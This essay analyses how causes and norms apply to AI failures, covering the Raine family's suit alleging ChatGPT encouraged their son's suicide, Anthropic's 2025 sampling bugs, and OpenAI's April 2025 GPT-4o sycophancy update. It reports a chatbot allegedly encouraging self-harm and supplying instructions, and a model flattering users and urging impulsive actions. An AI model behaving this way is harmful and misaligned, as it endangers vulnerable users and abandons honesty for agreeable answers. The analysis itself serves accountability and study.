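A better reason for choosing the narrower class would be that OpenAI could tell that Adam belonged to it. According to the Raines' figures in Fortune (2025), OpenAI's own systems classified 377 of his messages as self-harm content. If so, the company's software had already distinguished him from the average user. The figure does not show that any employee saw those flags at the time, or that the software could have acted on all of them. But the flags make the comparison with 800 million other users less relevant, because a developer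 with specific information about a conversation does not need to rely on the average.

The Raines also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. The family can cite this as evidence that ChatGPT's replies kept returning to the subject. But a referral to a crisis line also mentions suicide, so we can't tell from the total alone how much was encouragement and how much was an attempt to help.

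By the end, another such message was not unusual for Adam. In the pen experiments by Sytsma and colleagues, characters seemed more of a cause when they took pens habitually, but repeated signs of distress are better understood as a warning to whoever receives them. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that such signals can be spread across many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations, and that recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. This supports the company's point that the task is difficult, but it also means that how abnormal the input was should not be judged from any single message.

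All this makes "unforeseeable" the weakest of OpenAI's adjectives, at least in its everyday rather than legal sense. By July 2022, the company's guidelines already contained an instruction for conversations about self-harm, which indicates that it expected such conversations while Adam was alive. The October estimate cannot show what the company knew then. OpenAI could still argue that it did not expect a user to hide what he meant, but this narrower claim depends on how well Adam hid it.

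### What the terms prohibit

OpenAI relies on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", as PC Gamer reported. This prescriptive norm would apply however many people broke it, but it does not obviously cover everything a suicidal person might write. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a potentially "supportive space for people to process what they're feeling". Someone who accepts that invitation and admits to suicidal thoughts has not used the product for self-harm in any natural sense, whereas someone who asks for help carrying out a plan probably has.

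Only some of the 1.2 million people a week, an unknown share, therefore ask for what the policies forbid. To tell whether Adam's messages did, outsiders would need the chat logs, and the quotations each side has chosen from them are a poor substitute. This difficulty is the reverse of the one with xAI's unpublished policy, because OpenAI's rule is public but outsiders cannot check the conduct that supposedly broke it.

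OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of truth or factual information. This clause is less closely connected to the harm, because the Raines mainly complain about encouragement and instructions, and a second source confirming the instructions would not have made Adam safer. In Güver and Kneer's experiments, participants rated people as more of a cause of an outcome when they had broken a rule, even a pointless one. A reader should therefore check what obeying each clause would have prevented before counting a breach of it as a cause.

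The self-harm rule is relevant because the replies would not have occurred if the user had obeyed it. It is also unusual because it protects the person who breaks it. Hitchcock and Knobe argue for stopping a wrongdoer before burdening an innocent party. That argument has little force when the supposed wrongdoer is a child in danger and the burden would fall on the company that sells the product. A rule against self-harm is also least likely to influence people when it applies to them. If the purpose of naming a cause is to identify the best thing to change, the terms of use are an unpromising candidate.

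### A rule that the product does not enforce

People often agree to terms of use without reading them, and nothing public establishes whether Adam had read OpenAI's. If he did not know the rule, Kirfel and Phillips's findings suggest that breaking it should add little to how much people judge him to be a cause. If he disguised his intentions, as OpenAI claims, that would be stronger evidence that he knew it, because a user disguises a request only if he expects a refusal. But he may have expected one because of how the chatbot behaved, without knowing anything about the terms.

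The original pen study suggests that a rule still holds when people often break it, but the receptionist in that story had sent reminders and did not hand out the pens. In the Raines' account, the chatbot kept answering, which is more like a receptionist who forbids professors to take pens and then hands one over whenever a professor asks. Most of us would conclude that the rule was a formality, or that she had made an exception. None of the experiments tested a rule whose author helps people to break it.

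The Raines claim that OpenAI could have enforced the rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm. They want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone discusses self-harm methods, and OpenAI to verify ages and require parental consent.

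Age limits raise the same issue. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reported that Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state alleges that, until that August, anyone over 13 could open an account with a phone number or email address, without anyone confirming that a parent had agreed. A company that never checks for parental permission can expect some children to use its product without it.

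OpenAI can fairly reply that it did enforce its rules in part, since it says its safeguards responded to Adam more than 100 times. It can also reply that an unenforced rule can still be broken, just as a driver who speeds is breaking the law even if the police never stop him. But referring someone to a crisis line doesn't tell him that he has broken a rule, and it doesn't end the exchange. If the chatbot gave Adam a phone number and then went on to answer, he had reason to think the conversation was allowed.

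The rule's weight should therefore depend on how the chatbot responded. If it refused and Adam got an answer only by deceiving it, his breach explains much of what happened. If it identified what he was asking for and answered anyway, OpenAI's product had as much control over the reply as he did, and the terms of use hardly help to choose between them.

### The developer's own rules

The Raines also allege a breach by OpenAI, which they say loosened its rules on self-harm twice before Adam died. Under its July 2022 guidelines, the model was to refuse such conversations with a phrase such as "I can't answer that", according to TIME. In May 2024, days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that instruction with the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The model was now to give users a space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support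 and offer crisis resources, as Futurism reported, and it "should not change or quit the conversation".

Gizmodo dates these changes to 8 May 2024 and 12 February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), the Raines say the February revision, made two months before the death, weakened the safeguards further. Edelson told TIME that OpenAI had made an "intentional decision" to put engagement first.

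Because OpenAI had loosened the rule, a model that stayed in the conversation in early 2025 was doing what the Model Spec required, and its behaviour was abnormal only by the 2022 standard. As with Grok's prompts, whether the behaviour counts as abnormal depends on which version of the rules is the baseline. If the Raines are right that OpenAI should never have changed the rule, then the norm OpenAI violated was a duty of care towards its users, and no edition of the Model Spec can settle whether it met that duty.

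OpenAI's May 2024 guidance still prohibited the model from encouraging self-harm. If ChatGPT did encourage Adam, as his parents allege, it violated that policy and so a norm of proper functioning. This seems to conflict with Edelson's remark that Adam used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to act. The family can reconcile the two claims by arguing that the design made the failure likely. A model that must keep talking and tends to agree with the user may, over a long conversation, begin to give the encouragement its instructions forbid.

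Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o fell short of OpenAI's standards fairly often in difficult cases. Clinicians compared 630 responses to hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the GPT-5 model of October 2025 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI chose such test conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. It shows that a model that gave fewer undesired answers in these cases was possible by that autumn, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have built one a year earlier.

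The old refusal rule was not clearly safer either. A chatbot that answers a suicidal teenager with "I can't answer that" gives him no help and may confirm his belief that nobody will listen. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for its 2025 update and still trained the model to calm users and guide them to professional help, which it can do only by continuing to talk. The experts agreed on whether a response was desirable in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases. For the quarter or so of replies on which they disagreed, there is no settled norm of proper functioning to violate. However, the Raines' demand is narrower than the 2022 rule, and ending a conversation about methods is compatible with listening to someone in despair.

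After the Raines sued, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, according to Thubron. This returned younger users to something like the older rule. Adam's conversations would have been abnormal by the standard OpenAI adopted within months of his death. The change does not prove that the 2024 rule was wrong for him, since companies also change products to reduce legal risk.

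Each side gains by accusing the other of breaking a rule. If people judge companies as they judged the characters in Gill and colleagues' experiments, the terms of use will help OpenAI most with those who think it kept its own rules. The Raines' account of the Model Spec would then weaken the charge against their son as well as add one against the company. But the stories in those experiments involved two people of equal standing, not a teenager and a company that writes both sets of rules.

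Plaintiffs in later suits have gone further and challenged OpenAI's rules themselves. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, sued over advice about her medication that they say led to her death. Their lawyers base the case on how the Model Spec ranks its rules, rather than on a broken rule. They argue that it makes the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. Medication, they say, deserved the same protection as copyright. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

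Lawyers can make this argument only because OpenAI publishes its rules and ranks them. A developer with no written policy on self-harm or medication could not breach one, and a family's lawyers would have less to quote against it. If courts and the public judged developers only by their stated policies, developers would be safest stating as little as possible.

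## Anthropic's 2025 inference bugs: temperature and sampling

Some of Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers in August 2025, though nobody accused anyone of breaking a rule. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems used for inference, the process of running the models. Two of the bugs affected how a model picks its next word.

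### How a model picks a word

A language model computes a score for every word that could come next. (Strictly, it scores tokens, which can be parts of words.) Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one word at random, adds it to the text and starts again. If yᵢ is the score of word i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing word i, in the form Mistral AI gives, is

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(yₖ / T),

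where the sum covers every word in the vocabulary.

Suppose there are only two candidate words and their scores differ by 5. The formula then gives the less likely word a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(5/T)), which is 0.0067 at temperature 1. The probability falls to 0.00005 at temperature 0.5, which effectively doubles the gap between the scores, and rises to 0.076 at temperature 2, which halves the gap. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software usually takes the word with the highest score.

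Two other settings cut off the least likely words before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. Top-p sampling keeps words in order from most to least probable until their combined probability is at least p.

Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999 to avoid nonsense. Even this small cut-off matters because a reply contains many draws, so an event that is rare per word can be common per reply. If the excluded words had a combined probability of 0.1 per cent at every step, a 500-word reply without the cut-off would contain at least one of them about 39 per cent of the time.

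### Three bugs

The first bug was in routing and did not involve how the model picks words. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August.

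On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the corruption bug by misconfiguring servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear in the context. A few people who asked a question in English might have found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected.

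The compiler bug's history begins in December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable word when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable word could then disagree, which caused the word to be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the software used an approximate version of top-k that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely words, but under some conditions it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely word.

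In the two-word example, losing the top word would raise the other word's probability from 0.0067 to 1. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but again did not give the share of requests affected. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, listed Opus 3 as affected on 12 September.

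The figures for the routing bug depend heavily on the reference class. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, which also sells access to Claude, fewer than one in 250,000 requests (0.0004 per cent) went to the wrong servers. But about 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Even at the original rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent about 44 independent requests would have a 30 per cent chance of hitting the bug. The requests were not independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. A user in such a conversation could reasonably think that Claude had become worse in general, while most others saw nothing unusual.

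### A malfunction with no offender

All three bugs violated a norm of proper functioning. Anthropic aims to give users the same quality whichever hardware handles the request, and it admitted it had fallen short. It did not report that any engineer had skipped a check, but people will still readily call the software the cause if they treat it like the malfunctioning tools in Kominsky and Phillips's experiments.

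It is harder to say which part malfunctioned in the compiler bug. The bad replies needed both the faulty top-k operation and the removal of the workaround. The removal was the recent event, so it stands out when we ask what changed, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The top-k operation had been faulty for longer and was the part that did not work as intended. Anthropic replaced it with an exact version and accepted a small loss of efficiency. The 2024 "bug" was itself partly a misunderstanding, since the compiler was allowed to convert numbers to 32 bits by default.

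The habit of looking for something abnormal may also have slowed the search for the routing bug. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change was otherwise standard. An investigator looking for an unusual event will tend to overlook a routine one, even when the routine one explains the timing. Once Anthropic understood the problem, though, it was right to fix the abnormal condition. It corrected the routing without having to stop balancing its traffic.

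The bugs also took weeks to find for other reasons. The first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another.

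### Telling a fault from a changed model

A user who gets worse answers cannot tell whether the company has changed the weights, the sampling software or the servers. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If it had done so on purpose, the system would have been working as designed, and users would have been complaining about a decision, possibly a broken promise, rather than a malfunction.

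The best evidence on the compiler bug comes from running the same code on different hardware. Anthropic reduced the fault to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. That code contained no language model, so a change in Claude's weights could not have caused the fault. The fault also came and went with conditions unrelated to what a model has learned, such as whether debugging tools were switched on and the batch size, which is roughly how many requests the chip processes together. Whether someone got a bad reply could therefore have depended partly on how many other people were using Claude at that moment.

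Neither the corruption bug nor the compiler bug affected Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services. If the weights had deteriorated, customers there should have noticed too, provided those services ran the same weights.

The evidence is weaker for Sonnet 4. Anthropic reversed the change on that model as a precaution but could not reproduce the compiler bug there, so nobody knows whether the bug affected it. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account for most of the other details, as they relied on xAI's for Grok. But Anthropic shared its test code with the engineers who had developed the top-k algorithm, so those engineers could run it themselves.

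### What is a normal temperature?

Even when the sampling software works properly, someone may blame a failure on the temperature. Whether that temperature was abnormal depends on what counts as normal, which could be at least three things: the default, the value most people use or the value the developer recommends.

The default temperature in Anthropic's API is 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference documentation for Anthropic's Ruby library recommends values closer to 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and closer to 1 for creative ones. A developer who keeps the default when using Claude to mark multiple-choice tests is therefore going against this advice.

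Whether a temperature of 0.2 is good practice or a mistake can depend on the Gemini model. According to a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.0 flash thinking temperature*, a Google guide from February 2025 suggested 0.2 as a general starting point, while the default was 0.7 for one Gemini model and 1 for another. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* later strongly recommended keeping Gemini 3 at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse results, particularly in mathematics and reasoning.

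One user disputed the newer advice in another forum post, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, complaining that at 1.0 the model introduced bugs and made many changes to his code that he hadn't asked for. This is one person's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a developer's default may not be the best value for every job.

With many recent models, the question hardly arises, because developers have removed the choice.

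| Company | Default | Where other values still work | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 and some other models | The API returns an error |
| Google | 1.0 for Gemini 3 | Models before Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Those two models ignore the setting, and future ones will return an error |
| OpenAI | 1 for GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.1 and later, with reasoning effort set to "none" | The API returns an error |

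Anthropic tells developers using Claude Sonnet 5 to remove the sampling settings and guide the model through prompts, and its *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* gives the same advice. Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts non-default sampling settings, but Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warned on 3 November 2026 that text the model generates with them might lack the company's watermark. Such requests are permitted, but their departure from the default could matter to someone who later tries to establish where a text came from.

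The details for OpenAI come from developers who use its models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported getting an error after setting GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1, because the model supported only the default of 1. Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI products, explains that GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature only when their reasoning effort (how much they reason before answering) is set to "none". A table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* also shows that OpenAI's reasoning models generally take no sampling settings.

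Google says its API ignores the temperature for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a company's records could show a temperature of 0.2 that had no effect on the reply. An investigator who trusted the records might call the low temperature unusual and blame it for the failure, although changing it would have made no difference. The same request to Sonnet 5 would have failed because of the temperature value, so there would be no reply to explain.

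The default temperature may not be the most common one, because it applies only when nobody chooses a value. If the makers of popular products choose their own, most replies could come from some other setting. Finding out would require a count of requests, which the companies' documentation doesn't give. Where a model allows only 1.0, however, every request uses that value, so temperature is always present, like the oxygen in the forest fire. The developer also controls it in that case, so an operator can't be at fault for choosing it badly.

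Temperature 1 is also a natural reference point for the mathematics, because dividing the scores by 1 leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged. Replies sampled at temperature 1 still aren't necessarily safe or accurate.

### One reply in 100,000

A chatbot can also fail when every setting is at its default and all the software works. Suppose a customer asks an ordinary question about a medicine and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose, which happens in one reply in 100,000. If it had sampled its reply again, it would almost certainly have given the right dose.

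The customer got an extraordinarily unlucky draw. But a company whose chatbot gives a million such replies should expect about ten dangerous answers, and the chance of having none is roughly one in 22,000. The company can truthfully call each failure a freak event, but it can't claim that having some was surprising.

The bad dose needed both the draw and weights that gave the wrong answer some probability. If only frequency counts, the draw is the abnormal condition, because the same weights were also used for the 99,999 good replies. Icard and colleagues' formula then gives the draw a causal strength of almost exactly 1 and the weights a strength of 0.00001.

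But the draw violates no other norm. Software that samples at temperature 1 is supposed to pick a word with a probability of one in 100,000 about once in every 100,000 draws, and it would be faulty if it never did. In the corruption bug, by contrast, the software gave unlikely words a high probability, so drawing them was no longer bad luck. If we think a medical chatbot should not be able to give such an answer, then the weights are malfunctioning, not the draw. Setting the weights' normality to 0 in the formula raises their causal strength to 1, while the draw's stays at 0.99999, so the formula barely distinguishes the two.

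That norm cannot require a probability of zero, because the temperature formula gives every word some probability, however low its score. Top-k and top-p can remove unlikely words, but a rare reply need not contain any. Suppose the chatbot reaches the wrong dose through five wrong word choices in a row, each with a probability of 10 per cent. The whole sequence has a probability of one in 100,000, but each word is too likely for top-p to exclude at 0.99, and no single draw stands out as the unlucky one.

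A norm for the weights therefore has to set a tolerable failure rate, which should depend on the harm. A dangerous dose may be too many even at one in 100,000 replies, a rate that would be no concern for clumsy jokes. If a developer has never stated a rate, people can agree on how often the failure happens and still disagree about whether the model is defective.

The default temperature was also a condition of the failure. If each of the five choices is between only two words, halving the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of each wrong word from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, and the chance of all five being wrong to about one in 3.7 billion. An operator who could have lowered the temperature may therefore look careless, but lowering it helps only when the right word is already the more probable one. If the wrong word starts with a probability of 60 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 raises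 that to 69 per cent, and a temperature of 0 makes the error practically certain.

Hitchcock and Knobe propose that we name causes to find the best thing to change, which is different for the customer and the company. If the customer has some reason to doubt the first dose, he can ask again and will probably get the right one. The company cannot prevent unlucky draws one at a time, so it has to change the probabilities, by retraining the model or changing its prompt, or catch bad answers with a filter. I therefore expect the draw to be a satisfying explanation of one bad reply but a poor explanation of why customers keep getting them.

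### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Setting a tolerable failure rate is of little use if the company can't measure the actual rate. If a tester reads 10,000 replies, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing. She would need to read about 300,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two kinds of alternatives to plain sampling on small models. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, samples those more heavily and corrects for how uncommon they are. The other fits a curve to the model's scores and extrapolates to cases too rare to observe. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search for inputs did best.

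In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each query was to produce a given bad behaviour. The highest probability rose predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

Both papers suggest that a failure can be rare without being caused by random sampling. Wu and Hilton's models always picked the word with the highest score, so all the rarity came from the inputs. A rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every question has the same tiny risk of a dangerous answer, or that one question in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer every time. The company would see the same total number of dangerous answers in both cases, but in the second the customer's question is the rare condition, and asking it again would not help him.

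An engineer can start to distinguish these cases by running the same question many times at the same settings. If the dangerous dose keeps coming back, an unlucky draw was not the cause. If it almost never does, an unlucky draw is a better explanation, but a sampling fault is still possible, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next while the compiler bug was active. Setting the temperature to 0 would not have been enough to tell the two apart, since Anthropic warns that replies are not fully deterministic even then. The engineer would also have to run the question on different hardware and compare the failure rates.

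## The GPT-4o sycophancy update: a failure with no broken rule

In the last week of April 2025, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, the chatbot began to flatter its users. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). AI researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported neither an unauthorised change, like the one xAI blamed for Grok's replies, nor a software malfunction like Anthropic's.

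### How the update reached users

Late in training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

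Some invented figures show how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w,

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The flattering answer wins when w is above one third. Suppose w starts at zero and each of two changes adds 0.2 to it. With either change alone, the frank answer leads by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68. The structure is conjunctive, so an engineer who tests the changes one at a time will approve both.

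OpenAI's tests of the finished update also looked good. The update generally did well, including on behaviour, in offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to a model before release. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people preferred this version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

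Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of these subjective impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change altered a condition that nobody had called the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that people name causes to find the best thing to change, which fits the rollback better than the prompt change.

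### Did OpenAI follow its own procedure?

OpenAI never says outright that the update went through its review process. It describes how it "currently" reviews models, with offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. It then implies that the update was reviewed this way by listing A/B tests, offline evaluations and expert reviews among "all the right ingredients". It does not report the update's results on the safety evaluations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries partly fill this gap by reporting that the versions chosen for the user trial were among those that had scored highest on intelligence and safety.

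The post also leaves out who had the authority to release the update and what was supposed to happen if testers objected. OpenAI admits that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than the one for the safety risks it tracked. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. If there was no rule for how managers should respond to a tester's unease, they could ignore it without breaking any rule. The lack of a breach may therefore be due to how little the procedure required.

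Accounts also conflict over what the testers noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal objection. The difference still matters, because the decision to release the model looks like a misjudgment if colleagues had said only that it "felt off", but more like disregard for a warning if they had called it sycophantic.

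GPT-4o's replies did violate one written rule. The Model Spec of 11 April 2025, published two weeks before the release, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", and should give constructive feedback when people ask for a critique.

However, the replies are the outcome to be explained, and we can't tell from a rule against them which of their conditions was abnormal. The rule does imply that the new weights were defective, since they produced behaviour the model was not supposed to show. But if we say that the model flattered people because its weights made it flatter them, we still have to ask what was abnormal in how OpenAI trained and released it.

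### When every condition looks normal

The users are poor candidates for the abnormal condition. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and most of them presumably asked questions and rated answers as usual. They didn't need unusual settings to get the flattery, because it came from the model's default personality. Releasing an update wasn't unusual either, since OpenAI had released five major ones since launching GPT-4o in May 2024.

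| Condition | Unusual? | Against a rule in April 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Users liked agreeable answers | No | No |
| OpenAI updated the model | Not over the year, although few days had an update | No |
| Users' ratings became an extra reward signal | New in this update, by OpenAI's later account | No known rule |
| OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy | No, such tests had never been part of the process | No known rule, though the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour |
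| Managers put good test results ahead of testers' doubts | Unknown | No known rule |

Theories of causal strength differ widely on such a case. If the two training changes in the invented example each have a normality of 0.9, Icard and colleagues' formula gives each a score of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. As both become completely normal, both scores approach 1. Every necessary condition then counts as a strong cause, and none ranks above the others.

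Halpern and Hitchcock's rule can give the opposite result. When every condition is normal, changing any of them may produce a less normal world. The rule excludes such worlds, so no condition would then qualify as a cause.

People who discuss the April update do name causes, though. They may be using another standard, such as how the previous version behaved, what a careful company would have tested, or what OpenAI promised afterwards. Each standard would lead them to a different condition.

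### What was different from last time?

Change analysis is a formal method for the first of these comparisons. Investigators ask what was different from the last time things went well. The U.S. Department of Energy's incident investigation standard, *Causal Analysis* (2024), gives the example of a system that worked correctly 99 times and failed on the hundredth. The investigator describes the failure and a comparable situation without the problem, lists the differences, and works out whether each one contributed. The investigator records on a worksheet what was different, when, where, who was involved and how they managed the work.

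The natural comparison for HH is the version that OpenAI had released in late March, which employees called GG. Compared with GG, the training changes stand out, especially the use of ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its post, writing that each change "may have played a part". It did not publish those weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time.

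OpenAI's two accounts also differ on whether the ratings were new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer post, describes ratings as something the company already used to teach its models and says this update focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer post calls the ratings an additional reward signal that the update introduced. OpenAI may have used ratings in some other way before. If so, using them was normal and only their weight was new, and nobody outside the company can say at what point the weight became excessive.

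Change analysis misses anything that was already wrong in the comparison case. Here the comparison treats GG, which everyone was using again a few days after the rollback began, as the healthy version. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries include GG among them. Since March, Altman had been receiving puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Adam Raine died two weeks before HH's general release, so comparing HH with GG could not explain what ChatGPT told him. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* similarly argues that the update made things much worse but that chatbots were already reinforcing people's delusions.

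A list of differences between the two versions would also leave out the missing test for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of that research had become part of the release process, so GG had gone through the process without such a test too.

*Change Analysis*, an appendix to a guide for investigators, warns that those using the method may overlook a gradual change, or fail to notice that a recent change has combined with one made years earlier. It describes the method as adequate for relatively simple problems but generally not thorough enough to find all the causes of more complex ones.

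Under the Department of Energy's standard, investigators can also compare the failure with an ideal situation instead of an earlier one. If we take the Model Spec as the ideal, both GG and HH fall short, and the lack of a test for a behaviour that the spec discourages stands out. This comparison is risky because an investigator can put almost anything into an ideal. OpenAI's release process lacked many other tests, and we notice this one partly because we know what went wrong.

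There is some evidence that it was reasonable at the time to expect OpenAI to test for sycophancy. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic's evaluation shows that the test was feasible, though one competitor's practice doesn't make an industry standard.

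It is less certain that the test would have prevented the release. A bad score would have helped only if managers had acted on it, and they had already gone ahead despite doubts from their own expert testers. But they had given more weight to quantitative results than to those doubts, and a bad score would have been quantitative evidence for the testers' concerns.

### Judging April by the rules of May

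On 2 May, OpenAI said it would change its review so that problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, could block a release. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". That had been almost exactly the situation the previous week, so releasing HH would have breached the new rule.

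The effect on causal judgment could be large. The flattery reached users only because OpenAI trained the model in a certain way and released it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the training and the release decision each have a normality of 0.9. Each then scores 0.91 on Icard and colleagues' formula. If the new rule lowers the decision's normality to 0.1, the decision's score rises to 0.99 and the training's score falls to 0.19. The training now looks like a minor cause, although nothing about it has changed. Anyone who reads about the rule before learning its date could make this mistake.

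Using the new rule as evidence against the April decision is also circular. OpenAI wrote the rule because it had concluded that it should have given more weight to the testers' impressions, so the rule can't independently confirm that conclusion. If a town lowers a speed limit after a crash, it may be admitting that the old limit was too high, but the change doesn't show that the driver was speeding.

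Critics of the release can argue, without relying on the later rule, that a careful company would have investigated when experienced testers felt something was wrong, especially when its own Model Spec named the behaviour. That prescriptive norm existed in April, but it is much vaguer than a rule about what blocks a launch, so reasonable people can disagree about whether OpenAI met it. OpenAI's admission that it made the wrong call doesn't settle this, because a permissible decision can still be a bad one.

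If OpenAI again launches a model despite similar warnings, outsiders will be able to hold it to the new rule, which is a written commitment. The decision will be abnormal in a way the April one was not, because no such rule existed then.

### Had sycophancy become normal?

A practice can also be so common that people don't notice it violates an existing standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had a long history of erosion.

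Vaughan was looking for a case in which an organisation broke rules, and the Challenger launch at first seemed to her "a typical case of misconduct", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She later found that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as she explains in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) therefore presents the launch as a disastrous mistake.

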